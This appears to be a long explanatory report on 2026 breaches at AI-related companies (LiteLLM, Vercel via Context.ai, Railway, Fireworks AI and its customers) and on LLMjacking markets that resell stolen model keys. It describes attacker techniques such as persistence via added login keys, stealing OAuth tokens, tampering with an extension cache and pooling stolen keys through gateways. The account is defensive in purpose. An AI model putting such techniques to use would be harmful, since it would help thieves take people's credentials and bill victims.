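Attackers have already exploited the kind of risk in the last row. In June, CISA added another LiteLLM flaw to its list, one that let callers run commands on the gateway's server. Exploiting it required a valid key, but attackers could get around that by combining it with a second flaw. In an analysis first published at the end of August, Brandefense reported that attackers on such servers had copied the provider keys and the database and installed a cryptocurrency miner. They had also added their own login key and set a job to fetch and run instructions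 from their server every minute. Upgrading LiteLLM afterwards would have fixed the flaw, but the attackers could still have logged in with the key they had added.

Replacing the keys before rebuilding the server can also fail. Brandefense reported that intruders who attacked RAGFlow, a tool that finds documents for AI models to use, inserted code to capture each new provider key as an administrator entered it. The code survived restarts, so an administrator whose server is compromised this way has to rebuild it first, then install new keys and revoke the old ones.

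Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported further flaws on 15 October. Trail of Bits, a security company, has since finished reviewing the code, and LiteLLM announced that it would release fixes over three to four weeks. LiteLLM now distributes fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them, because a public fix can show attackers how a flaw works. April's quick attack supports that reasoning. However, until a fix is published, users without access to the registry remain vulnerable without knowing it.

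### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

On 27 May 2026, LiteLLM exposed the master key to an internal system for running AI agents when a configuration file containing it went into one of the company's public code repositories. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and put the key on a list for revocation. But nobody revoked it, so the key still worked, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's account of what followed.

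On 10 October, four and a half months later, an attacker used the key. The agent system needed access to GitHub, where LiteLLM stores its code, and somebody had given it an unrestricted token from the organization owner's account. The master key to an experimental tool therefore gave control over all the company's code, which nobody seems to have intended. The attacker then used the token to collect more credentials, including those of two engineers, and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

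On 21 October the attacker used LiteLLM's own release system to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. Releases normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed that rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it, and the attacker had tokens for two engineers. Wang notes that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

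The precautions LiteLLM had taken after March didn't prevent the malicious release in October. The company had started signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from, and Dholakia and Jaff had expected such checks to protect users even if attackers published something with stolen credentials. But the official system built and signed the malicious release, so the signature correctly identified its source. The official Docker images, which had been safe in March, were also affected.

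PyPI offered the bad version for about an hour and three-quarters, and LiteLLM removed the last Docker images about an hour after that. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malware took the provider keys from the gateway's database as well as the usual passwords and cloud credentials. Martin reported that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, which is not a count of victims because a build system may download the same package many times a day. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz saw this as a sign of LLMjacking, the use or resale of stolen model access. As of 26 October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

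LiteLLM responded by revoking every token for its internal systems and its suppliers' platforms, including those it had no evidence the attacker had reached. Revoking one key in May would have blocked the attacker's route.

### Braintrust asks every customer to replace keys

A company can have the same problem without running a gateway. Companies use Braintrust's platform to test how well their AI applications perform. The platform often has to call a model on the customer's account to run a test, so customers store their provider keys on the platform.

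After an intruder got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts, Braintrust asked every customer in May 2026 to replace the keys they had stored with it. Customers had no software to upgrade, because the break-in was on Braintrust's side. But a stolen key would still have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, even after Braintrust secured its account and deleted its own copies. The keys belonged to the customers' accounts with those providers, so each customer had to create a new key there and revoke the old one.

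## Context.ai and Vercel: permissions passed from one service to the next

On 19 April 2026, Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed that an intruder had read some of its customers' environment variables. The intruder had started at Context.ai, a small maker of AI tools. Unlike Braintrust's customers, who had chosen to give Braintrust their keys, most of the affected Vercel customers had no dealings with Context.ai. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer either, but one of its employees had signed up for a Context.ai product with a work account.

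### From one computer to other companies' keys

The security company Trend Micro traces the intrusion to about February 2026, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's machine. Such malware copies saved passwords and session cookies, which often let a thief into services the victim was signed in to. Trend Micro originally put the start around June 2024 but later corrected the date.

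Context.ai's own account, *Security Update* (2026), begins in March and does not mention the malware. The company reported that it had found and stopped an intruder that month in the AWS environment that served Context AI Office Suite. In this product for individuals, AI agents could write documents and presentations and also act in a user's other applications. The agents accessed those applications through OAuth grants, which are permissions a user gives one service to access another without a password. Context.ai hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer, and shut down both the environment and the product.

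On 19 April, with information from Vercel, Context.ai concluded that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens, which it had missed earlier. Shutting down its own servers did not disable those tokens, because a copied token can be used directly with Google.

One token appears to have belonged to the Vercel employee, whose work account was on Google Workspace, Google's package of email, calendars and documents for companies. According to Vercel, the attacker took over that Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. Vercel's bulletin does not explain how the attacker used a token to take control of the Google account. A token normally lets its holder make certain requests, such as reading files, but not sign in as the user. The attacker could, however, have found a way in by reading password resets or sign-in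 links in the employee's email, or passwords saved in documents.

Once inside, the attacker listed customers' environment variables and decrypted those that customers had not marked "sensitive". Vercel called the attacker highly sophisticated, citing their speed and detailed knowledge of its API, though it had some reason to say so after losing its customers' secrets. Neither company has reported a flaw in OAuth or in Google's software, and the attacker seems to have relied mostly on permissions that already existed.

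| What the attacker had | Inherited permission that led further | Who could have narrowed it |
|---|---|---|
| A Context.ai employee's computer | The employee's access to company systems | Context.ai, by limiting which systems one login could reach |
| Context.ai's AWS environment | Its users' permission to act for them at Google | Context.ai, by storing fewer tokens and revoking all of them in March |
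| The Vercel employee's Google account | The employee's way into Vercel | The employee, by refusing the grant; Vercel, by blocking unreviewed apps |
| The employee's Vercel account | The employee's access to internal systems | Vercel, by giving the account less access or asking for fresh proof of identity |
| Vercel's internal systems | The platform's ability to decrypt unmarked variables | Vercel, by protecting them by default; customers, by marking them |
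| A customer's model key | The customer's access to a provider's models | The customer, by restricting the key |

Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply chain attack, because the attacker went through Context.ai to reach its users and then through Vercel to reach Vercel's customers. Vercel wrote that the incident originated at Context.ai, and Context.ai wrote that Vercel's settings had let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both are right, but Vercel could have stopped the attack at three points, and of the two, only Vercel had any duty to the customers whose keys were exposed.

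### Why a new password does not end a grant

A service authorized through OAuth holds a token instead of the user's password, so changing the password does not revoke the grant. The service can keep renewing its access.

An app's token keeps working after the user changes her password. This is usually what she wants, because she doesn't have to reconnect her calendar app and everything else she has approved. But if she changes the password because she suspects a thief, a thief with a stolen token keeps their access, and she may think she has shut them out. A second login factor, such as a code from her phone, doesn't help much either, because she proved who she was when she approved the app, and the token's holder doesn't have to prove it again.

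Google cancels refresh tokens that cover Gmail when the user changes her password, but a token that covers only files can survive. To be sure the access ends, the user has to remove the app in her account settings, or her company's administrator or the app's maker has to revoke the grant. Whoever does this must first know that the grant exists, and an employee can quickly add something like a browser extension and then forget about it. Vercel therefore published the identifier of Context.ai's Google app so that other companies could search for it, and warned that the app's compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organizations. According to Borecraft (2026), Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security connected the grant to a Context.ai Chrome extension that is no longer available.

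### What "Allow All" covers

When an app requests access to a Google account, Google shows the user a list of the permissions the app is requesting, such as reading her files or sending mail in her name. Each permission corresponds to a scope. A user who allows all of them may still not be giving the app access to everything in her account. Context.ai's statement does not list the scopes its app requested.

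The grant is also limited to what the user herself can open. In a company that can be a lot, because it usually includes every folder that colleagues have shared with her or with all staff. The Vercel employee's grant was probably limited in this way. Context.ai wrote that the employee's action had granted broad permissions "in Vercel's enterprise Google Workspace", which could mean access to everybody's accounts, but an administrator has to allow that through a separate setting, and Vercel described the takeover of one individual's account.

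Google Workspace administrators can block outside apps until someone has reviewed them, which would probably have stopped the Vercel employee at the consent screen. But employees then have to wait for approval, and some will copy work files into a personal account and use the tool there, where the company can't see it. In that case, a stolen token would expose the copied files but not the employee's work account.

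AI assistants ask for more permissions than most apps because their makers can't know what a user will want. A phone app that displays a calendar only needs to read the calendar. An assistant asked to prepare slides for Thursday's client meeting may have to find the meeting in the calendar, search the mailbox for what the client wanted, take last quarter's figures from a shared folder and save a new file. If one permission is missing, the assistant has to stop and ask. To work while the user is away, it also needs a refresh token, which the maker has to store. Asking for everything once also helps sales, because the product is easier to try than one that interrupts its user every few minutes.

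A maker could ask for each permission only when a task first needs it. A user would then grant access to her files only if she ever made slides, for example. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading, so this would help less than it seems, but it would still keep unused permissions out of the maker's store of tokens.

Arcade's *Vercel ContextAI and the OAuth hoarding problem* blames that store. If an outside app keeps long-lived, broad tokens for all its users, an attacker who breaks into it can enter every connected company. Arcade works on security for AI agents, so it has an interest in the subject, but it describes the pattern as decades old and finds no fault in any language model. Foulger (2025), in *Unpacking the Salesloft incident*, described an earlier, widespread campaign of data theft in which attackers used OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent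 connected to the sales platform Salesloft. Google had reported on that campaign eight months before Vercel's disclosure. AI mostly makes the problem larger rather than changing how it works, because an assistant's tokens tend to give access to more than a calendar app's would.

### The variables nobody had marked

Vercel disclosed that the attacker read "non-sensitive" variables, meaning those that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel stored these variables in encrypted form, but its systems could turn them back into readable text. Even an OpenAI key counted as non-sensitive if its owner had never touched the setting, and Vercel tells customers to check unmarked variables for API keys, tokens, database credentials and signing keys.

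A marked variable still reaches the customer's program when it runs, but nobody can read the value back afterwards. VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* notes that Vercel had no evidence that the attacker accessed any marked values, so the setting appears to have worked for customers who used it.

There are decent reasons for leaving variables readable. Many hold settings that aren't secret, such as the site's language or the address of a test server. Developers want to see the values when they look for a fault, and may need to copy them into a new project. If they couldn't read them back, they would have to keep the originals somewhere else, and a hurried team might use a text file or a chat message, which is a worse place for a key than Vercel. Turning on protection for existing variables could also break scripts that read them.

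But one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Suppose six of her 20 variables are secrets. If protection is optional, she has to remember to turn it on six times, and one lapse leaves a key readable to an intruder. If protection is the default, she can turn it off for the other 14, and if she forgets one, she has to look up and retype a harmless value. Platforms also know that most people leave settings alone. Protection by default, with an easy way to turn it off for a single variable, seems clearly better for anything that might be a secret.

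Vercel has moved in that direction, though accounts differ on how far. Its bulletin lists "stronger defaults" among the improvements it was making. Cybercrime Club's *Vercel Context AI OAuth supply chain breach* goes further, stating that Vercel had made "sensitive" the default and was applying it to old variables too. A default that covers only new variables would leave every older key as readable as before, so existing customers have reason to check their own settings.

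### How the damage could reach AI providers

The attack didn't involve breaking into OpenAI, Anthropic or any other model provider, but it could still expose their customers' keys. A customer who hosts a chatbot on Vercel usually keeps its model key there in an environment variable, and an intruder at Vercel can copy the key if the variable isn't marked as sensitive. The customer may then be billed for the intruder's use of the model because a Vercel employee tried out an office assistant.

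How often that happened is unknown. Vercel confirmed that the attacker had compromised unmarked variables belonging to a limited subset of customers, and it later found a small number of further accounts in a wider search of its logs. It did not say in its bulletin how large either group was, how many of the variables held model keys, or whether anyone had used those keys. In the same search, Vercel found signs of compromise in some other customer accounts, which it considers unrelated and does not think began on its systems. Vercel declared the matter closed on 16 October.

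The advice to replace keys covered many more people. Vercel told customers to treat every unmarked secret as potentially exposed and replace it, so replacing a secret did not necessarily mean it had been stolen. Vercel also warned that deleting a project or an account would not make a copied secret harmless.

Trend Micro noted that one customer reported having credentials flagged as leaked nine days before the disclosure. If those credentials came from Vercel, someone was already circulating or using them before other customers were warned. One report isn't enough to establish that they came from Vercel, because keys leak in many other ways, including through the customer's own code.

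The weakest evidence came from someone who used the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, to try to sell what they said was stolen Vercel data. According to Borecraft, ShinyHunters disowned the seller, apparently an impersonator, and the listing disappeared. The seller may still have had real data, but an anonymous seller gains by exaggerating, so the listing adds nothing reliable to what Vercel confirmed.

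Vercel also publishes software packages that developers install. An attacker who tampered with them could have done much more damage by spreading malware, as LiteLLM's attackers did in March. Vercel checked its packages together with GitHub, Microsoft, the package site npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering.

### Railway: the same store of keys, with a bill attached

Six months later, attackers got into Railway, another hosting platform, and this time somebody certainly used the stolen model keys. At the time, Railway built several customers' applications on the same machine, and each build was supposed to be isolated from the others. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an attacker used a previously unknown flaw on 20 October to read files outside their own build. One file held a credential that Railway's servers used to finish builds,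 for example by storing the completed application. Railway had meant it only for that work, but its internal task scheduler, Temporal, also accepted it as proof of a trusted client, which again was a permission nobody had decided to give.

The attacker used the scheduler to read the histories of 353 builds, including stored variables, as Antipov (2026) reported in *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы*. The credential also let the attacker copy Railway's own source code. Engineers received an alert six and a half hours after the break-in and replaced the credential that afternoon. They believed they had contained the attack because they did not yet know about the copied code.

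The attacker used the code to find a second way in. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* describes a misconfigured login mechanism that gave the attacker temporary cloud credentials, and through them access to the encrypted customer variables and the information needed to decrypt them. According to Antipov, the attacker spent two and a half hours on the morning of 21 October sending requests to the service that manages Railway's encryption keys, and picked out secrets for AI providers first.

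Vercel's "sensitive" setting, like any similar one, can offer only limited protection. A hosting platform has to give each program its variables in readable form, so some part of the platform must be able to decrypt them. Hiding the values from staff and dashboards blocks the route the attacker used at Vercel, but it does not protect them from an intruder who reaches the part that decrypts them, as Railway's did.

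Railway said that at most 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000, were affected. Many headlines used that figure, but it is an upper limit, because Railway's logs show where decryption could have succeeded, not which values the attacker obtained. Railway did confirm that the attacker stole linked tokens belonging to 1,852 users, including OAuth tokens for GitHub. It revoked them and found no sign that anyone had used them to enter Railway accounts.

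Unauthorized charges for AI models came to about $740,000. We can't tell from that total how many keys the thieves used. If they had run up $1,000 on each key, 740 keys would account for the whole sum, far fewer than 100,000 workspaces. Railway asked the providers for refunds and promised to cover whatever they refused. The gateway company OpenRouter refused, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

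In its first public notice, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), Railway told all users to replace every variable, though it already thought the attack had affected only some of them. It published the notice at 20:44 UTC on 21 October, 16 hours after the attacker began decrypting. Stolen keys can be tested much sooner than that. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), of the security company Wiz, followed two business keys stolen in one of that month's breaches and found that somebody had tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft. They counted at least nine AI developer platforms, including Railway, that disclosed incidents in October, and found no single flaw behind all the incidents.

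Railway also asked the AI providers to revoke its customers' keys directly. A provider can do that in seconds, while thousands of customers may take days to read an email and act on it. But an application stops working when its key is revoked, and Railway had paused all deployments during the investigation. A customer whose provider revoked the key that morning might have had a replacement ready but been unable to add it to the running program until Railway let builds resume.

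## Fireworks AI: keys that customers and a model host hold for each other

Vercel and Railway had their customers' keys because the customers' programs ran there and needed them. Fireworks AI's main business is running AI models, but it had customers' keys too, because companies had given it access to their storage and to services they used elsewhere. In October 2026, intruders got into its systems twice, and Uber, Cursor and Notion later traced losses to Fireworks.

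Fireworks runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, for companies that don't want to run the machines themselves. These companies send their requests to Fireworks and pay for the answers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks has over 10,000 customers and reached a valuation of $17.5 billion in July.

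### Access in both directions

Customers call Fireworks's models with keys that Fireworks issues, as with any provider. But Fireworks also needs access to customers' systems for some of its work.

Suppose a furniture shop wants to know how well a model answers questions about returns. It gives Fireworks 500 questions and a short program that scores each answer. The program may call a second model, hosted by OpenAI, to judge the answers, or look up orders in the shop's database. The program runs on Fireworks's machines, so the shop has to store its OpenAI key and database password there, usually as environment variables. Braintrust, the testing platform that asked every customer to replace keys in May, stored those keys for much the same reason.

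Fireworks may also need access to a customer's files for training. A customer with many training examples may keep them in its own cloud storage and give Fireworks a key to them. The customer controls the storage but not the machines where Fireworks keeps the key.

An intruder at Fireworks could use such keys to enter systems that Fireworks did not run. The shop could have put a spending limit on its Fireworks key and restricted it to one model, but neither setting would have protected its database, because both apply only to requests that the shop sends to Fireworks.

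### Two break-ins

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without authorization. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a summary of Fireworks's bulletins, reports that the intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These variables included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. When Fireworks published its first notice on 9 October, it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests.

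The second break-in came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The company had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, an intruder used the company to reach the machines and ran an unauthorized program on them, which exposed more customer data. According to a person familiar with the matter cited by Claims Journal, the breach included tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data.

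On 9 November, Fireworks published what it had learned with Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The intruders had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the notice, lists invoices, billing addresses, account balances, and the names and descriptions customers had given their resources. Such details can help a thief choose which customer to attack next.

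The loss of model weights sets this case apart from the earlier ones, because the intruders must have got to the machines or storage behind the API. "Incomplete" may mean that training had not finished or that the intruders copied only some of the files. *Uber drivers’ licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* (Stan, 2026) took it to mean that training had not finished, as did 杨. A model can run before its training is finished, but usually not with files missing. Since Fireworks works with open models, a thief would probably gain only what a customer's training had added to a public model. That could still be a serious loss to the customer, but nobody has reported the theft of a restricted model like Mythos.

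Fireworks does not store payment card numbers, so the intruders could not have taken them. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks found no effect on its service for live requests, its Training SDK (tools for customers to program their own training) or a product called Nexus. According to 杨, none of the three keeps customer data by default, and Fireworks had no evidence that prompts or answers from live requests had leaked.

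Such a policy, which providers call zero data retention, covers only the data that passes through a live request. The data the three customers lost was in storage Uber had built, storage Cursor had shared, and a dataset of Notion chats. So a customer could have sent every live request under zero retention and still have lost all its training examples.

After the break-ins, Fireworks replaced credentials, removed excess permissions and tightened its network. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets themselves for some kinds of work. It has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

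### Uber: a reader with permission

Uber had created a cloud storage environment so that Fireworks could do its work. On 7 October, someone used compromised Fireworks credentials to read images of driver's licences there, along with names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

*Uber* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that a filing Texas recorded on 13 November puts the number of people affected by the theft at 149,346 nationally. That is about 19 times the total of 7,870 repeated in news reports, which came from the first notices to three states: 3,430 people in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Each state's notice counts only its own residents, so their sum was never a national estimate. Uber was notifying drivers and couriers, and nothing published so far indicates that passengers' data was in the storage.

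Stan noted that it was unclear why a company that runs AI models had access to driver's licences. Uber's notice to Iowa, as Lazzaroni describes it, listed both the licence images and text extracted from them, so Uber may have used a model to read licences or collected examples to train one. Uber hasn't confirmed either. According to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026), the attackers extracted the text themselves, but if Lazzaroni's description is right, the text was probably already in the storage.

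Uber's cloud security team monitored the storage, but no alert fired. The attackers had valid credentials and used routes that Uber had already approved for Fireworks. A system that looks for wrong passwords or unknown accounts would not have detected them, since the credentials were meant for reading these files.

A sudden rise in reads might still have exposed the attackers, depending on how Fireworks normally used the storage. Opening 149,000 licences in a night would stand out if Fireworks usually opened 200 a day, but the theft could look like another training run if Fireworks read the whole collection each time it trained a model. Uber has not published how much Fireworks normally read.

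Uber had set up separate storage for Fireworks, and that precaution worked. According to CyberSec24, Uber said that the stolen credentials did not give access to its other systems. The attackers apparently found nothing in the separate storage that let them go further.

### Cursor: more credentials inside the files

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had also given Fireworks access to separate storage, but some of the files there contained working credentials. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, is the most detailed account from any of the three customers.

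Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key to a cloud storage bucket, a container for files. An attacker got the key, which Cursor says Fireworks exposed, and copied data from the bucket. The key was read-only, so it allowed the attacker to copy files but not to change or delete them.

The bucket held agent traces, which are records of sessions in which an AI agent worked on a user's code. Most were from 2025. Cursor was allowed to train models on the traces, which came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode. A small number contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in the bucket, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials in those traces.

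Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into several online tools that Cursor uses and found archived source code, some customer support data and emails, usage figures, and summaries of some agent conversations. The attacker also found credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team, presumably while asking for help.

Cursor has not explained how credentials from customers' sessions could open its own tools. Its programmers presumably use Cursor, so some of their sessions may have been among the traces. If the credentials that worked came from the 2025 sessions, they had stayed valid for at least nine months.

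### How secrets get into a trace

A language model can't look at a user's files by itself. When a coding agent needs to see a file, the program around the model opens it and adds the contents to the conversation. The program also adds the output of every command. The model needs that text to decide what to do next. A trace without it would be much less useful for training, because nobody could tell why the model took its next step.

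Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why her company's nightly invoices have stopped. The agent opens the settings file, runs the invoice program and reads the error. When it asks for help, she gives it a password. The session's trace now contains three of her company's secrets, though she never decided to put them into a training set.

| What happens in the session | What the trace records | Would a search for known key formats find it? |
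|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the settings file | A provider's API key | Probably, because many providers' keys begin with the same few characters |
| The invoice program fails | An error message that includes the database's address and password | Only if the search also covers passwords inside addresses |
| She types "log in as billing, it's marble-otter-44" | The password in an ordinary sentence | Probably not |

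Companies can remove secrets before they store a trace, but only those their filter recognizes. A stricter filter would also delete more harmless text, including code that the trace is meant to record. If a million traces contained 20,000 secrets, a filter that caught 99.5% of them would still miss 100. The attacker at Cursor needed only a few secrets that still worked.

Kenney and colleagues had warned about the copies that an agent leaves behind. At Cursor, copies also went into storage that another company could read. The user, Cursor and the model host each had a part in protecting the same key, and the user could not see where it had gone.

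Since the theft, Cursor has added secret scanning to all its code repositories and extended scanning to other internal data. Scanning finds a secret only after it has been stored. It shortens the time a thief has to find the secret there, but it doesn't help with copies that another company has made.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October the attacker moved from Cursor's data to its users' computers. Anthropic publishes an extension that adds Claude Code, its coding agent, to code editors. Cursor's users can install the extension from a marketplace, which serves many files from a cache of stored copies. Using another stolen credential, the attacker put malicious versions of the extension directly into that cache.

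The original source, a public registry called Open VSX, never had the malware, so a user who checked the extension there would have found nothing wrong. Cursor also stressed that Anthropic had not published the malicious copy and that the attack didn't use a flaw in Anthropic's product.

Cursor's marketplace offered the tampered extension for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The extension tried to install an SSH backdoor, which would let the attacker log in to the developer's computer later. Cursor therefore warned that removing the extension might not be enough.

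At most 5,000 users could have received it, because that is how many requested the affected versions that day. The attacker never reached the separate system that distributes Cursor's own app and its official updates.

Privacy Mode kept a user's sessions out of the bucket, but it gave these developers no protection, because someone who had turned it on could still have installed the extension, perhaps without ever having heard of Fireworks. A programmer's computer also tends to hold keys for several other services, so each successful backdoor could have given the attacker more credentials to try.

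Cursor accepted part of the blame, writing that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". It moved all its model requests away from Fireworks, deactivated the key and replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had taken. Where possible, it also restricted where its suppliers' credentials can be used. That would stop a thief who copies a key to another machine, but probably not one who uses it from inside the supplier's own network. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and blocked it.

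### Notion: chats without the tool results

Notion makes software for notes and shared documents, with a built-in AI assistant. It used Fireworks to run open models in its product and to categorize chats for Insights, a feature that showed customers how their staff used the assistant. The attackers took chat transcripts that Notion had used for Insights.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that under 1% of workspaces were affected. In the vast majority of those, nothing attached to the transcripts identified the author or the workspace. That makes it harder to search the data for a particular company, but the text of a chat can still identify people. For example, a request for help with a letter to a named client about an unpaid bill identifies at least the client.

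The transcripts also left out the results of tool calls, meaning whatever the assistant had fetched from documents or other services. Secrets often enter coding traces through such results without the user typing them, so Notion's transcripts should contain fewer secrets than Cursor's traces. Users may still have pasted some in, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had given the assistant in the relevant period.

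Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted all its data there the next day. It said the incident was not a breach of its own systems, which is true as far as anyone knows. But its customers had given their chats to Notion, and many had probably never heard of Fireworks.

### Who knew when

The three customers learned of their exposure weeks apart.

| Company | When it learned | How it learned | When it began notifying its own users or drivers |
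|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 9 October | Fireworks told it | 10 November |
| Cursor | Date not published, but no later than 29 October | Its own monitoring | 30 October |
| Notion | 2 November for test data, 6 November for possible customer data | Fireworks told it | 9 November |

The attacker read Uber's files a day after Fireworks had found the misuse of its credentials and begun to contain it. A warning on 6 October might have let Uber cut the connection in time. But to give that warning, Fireworks would have had to know within hours which customers' systems the stolen credentials could open, and it may not have known.

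Uber cut the connection on 9 October and established four days later that someone had taken personal data. Notices to drivers began going out four weeks after that. During those weeks, drivers had no particular reason to watch for someone opening an account in their name. Companies often need time to work out whom to notify, and they have legal deadlines for doing so. Notion notified its customers within three days of hearing that their data might be involved, but it could tell them far less until Fireworks confirmed the full dataset on 8 November.

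On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned Notion about customer data. This was a month after Fireworks had found the first misuse of credentials and 13 days after the second break-in.

Braintrust warned its customers much faster. It discovered its breach on 4 May and emailed them the next day, SecurityWeek reported. Some customers probably replaced keys that the attacker had never seen, but nobody had to wait for a full investigation.

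Fireworks's public notice of 9 October gave its other customers a chance to act, but it described access to evaluation secrets in a limited number of accounts. At the time, Fireworks had no evidence of access to datasets. A customer who had shared a storage bucket for training but stored no evaluation secrets could reasonably have concluded that the notice did not apply to them.

### What is still unproven

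Fireworks has not said how the attacker got its internal credentials. Malware on an employee's computer, a tampered software package or an old key that nobody revoked could each explain this, and each had already caused a breach at another company in 2026. Nothing published so far favours one of them. Other companies can therefore learn what the credentials gave access to, but not which mistake exposed them.

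It's also unclear whether one break-in led to all three customers' losses. David points out that none of the companies' public statements confirms this. The break-in through the cloud supplier on 24 October cannot have caused Uber's loss, because the attacker had already read Uber's files on 7 October.

Either break-in could have exposed Cursor's storage key. The key could have been among the secrets that the attacker read in early October. If it came from the development machines instead, the attacker had about five days to copy the bucket, find working credentials, get through several of Cursor's tools and tamper with the extension. That would be fast, though not impossible for someone who tests stolen keys automatically. The earlier break-in seems somewhat more likely, but Cursor has not published when the attacker copied the bucket or when it deactivated the key.

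The timing of the warnings to Notion points to the second break-in instead. This is weak evidence, because in November Fireworks was still finding new effects of the first break-in.

The same attackers may not have been responsible for both incidents. Fireworks attributes the early October break-in to a criminal group that makes money by selling stolen access to AI models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's notice as saying that "the unauthorized third party" reached the development machines on 24 October, which suggests that Fireworks means the same intruder. But Claims Journal reported that Fireworks gave no information about who was behind the later incident. Bot Mutiny could not check the attribution and describes it as Fireworks's own claim. According to Stan, no group has claimed responsibility for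 the theft.

Evaluation secrets and programmers' computers often contain model keys, so a group that resells model access would have good reason to want both. Driver's licences are no use for that trade. The group may have copied whatever the credentials gave access to and planned to sell the rest elsewhere, or someone else may have had the same credentials.

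## Jet Night: the resale of stolen model access

Fireworks blamed its first break-in on a group that sells stolen access to AI models. Jet Night, a shop in that trade, offered unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. It could afford that price because other people were billed for its customers' requests. Google estimated that one company's share of those bills was nearly $1 million.

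The estimate comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), which Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published on 2 November. Mandiant had investigated several such thefts during the year, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Companies tend to call Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so an average theft probably costs less than the estimate. The term "LLMjacking" dates from May 2024, when *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models and planned to sell the access while the account's owner paid.

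### Why a company's key is worth stealing

Leading models are expensive to use. According to Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team that worked with Fireworks, many providers set no limit on usage because they don't want to interrupt customers whose needs are hard to predict. These providers bill for usage afterward, so the owner of a stolen key may not notice the theft until the thief has used a great deal.

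An integrator's key is especially useful to resellers. An airline's help chat, for example, sends thousands of requests a day, at all hours and for strangers, so its account probably has generous limits. A few hundred extra requests would stand out much less there than on the account of someone who normally sends 20 a day.

The key is also tied to someone else's account. Commercial providers look for abuse and close the accounts responsible, and a payment leaves a trail investigators can follow, as Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* points out. A buyer who wants a model's help with a break-in may care more about hiding their identity than about the discount.

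Even companies that don't use AI can become victims. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of Mandiant's cases, the victims had never activated the model services in their cloud accounts, and the intruders activated them. The stolen logins had permission to turn on an expensive service, and a company can easily overlook that permission when nobody there has ever used it.

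### From the theft to the subscriber

Google found that the people who steal access to models are often not the people who sell it. The thieves take cloud credentials, tokens and active sessions, or find keys that developers have left in public code. The sellers, whom Google calls "LLM Mixers", check what each credential gives access to and pool the ones that work.

The pool is a gateway, much like LiteLLM, except that its provider keys are stolen. A subscriber gets a key that works only at the shop, and the gateway attaches one of the stolen keys to each of her requests and records her usage. If a victim revokes a stolen key, the gateway can switch to another, and the subscriber may not notice.

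Mixers don't need special software for this. Google's investigators found them using open-source gateways along with their own relays, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. A thief can give each subscriber a separate virtual key using the same gateway features that would have let Tamarack Mutual give one to each of its programs.

Some intruders create more ways in once they have access. Google told TechRadar that a group it tracks as UNC6993 tried to create additional keys in victims' cloud projects and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts to get around rate limits, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing. Revoking the first stolen key would not have stopped either attacker for long.

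### What eight hours cost

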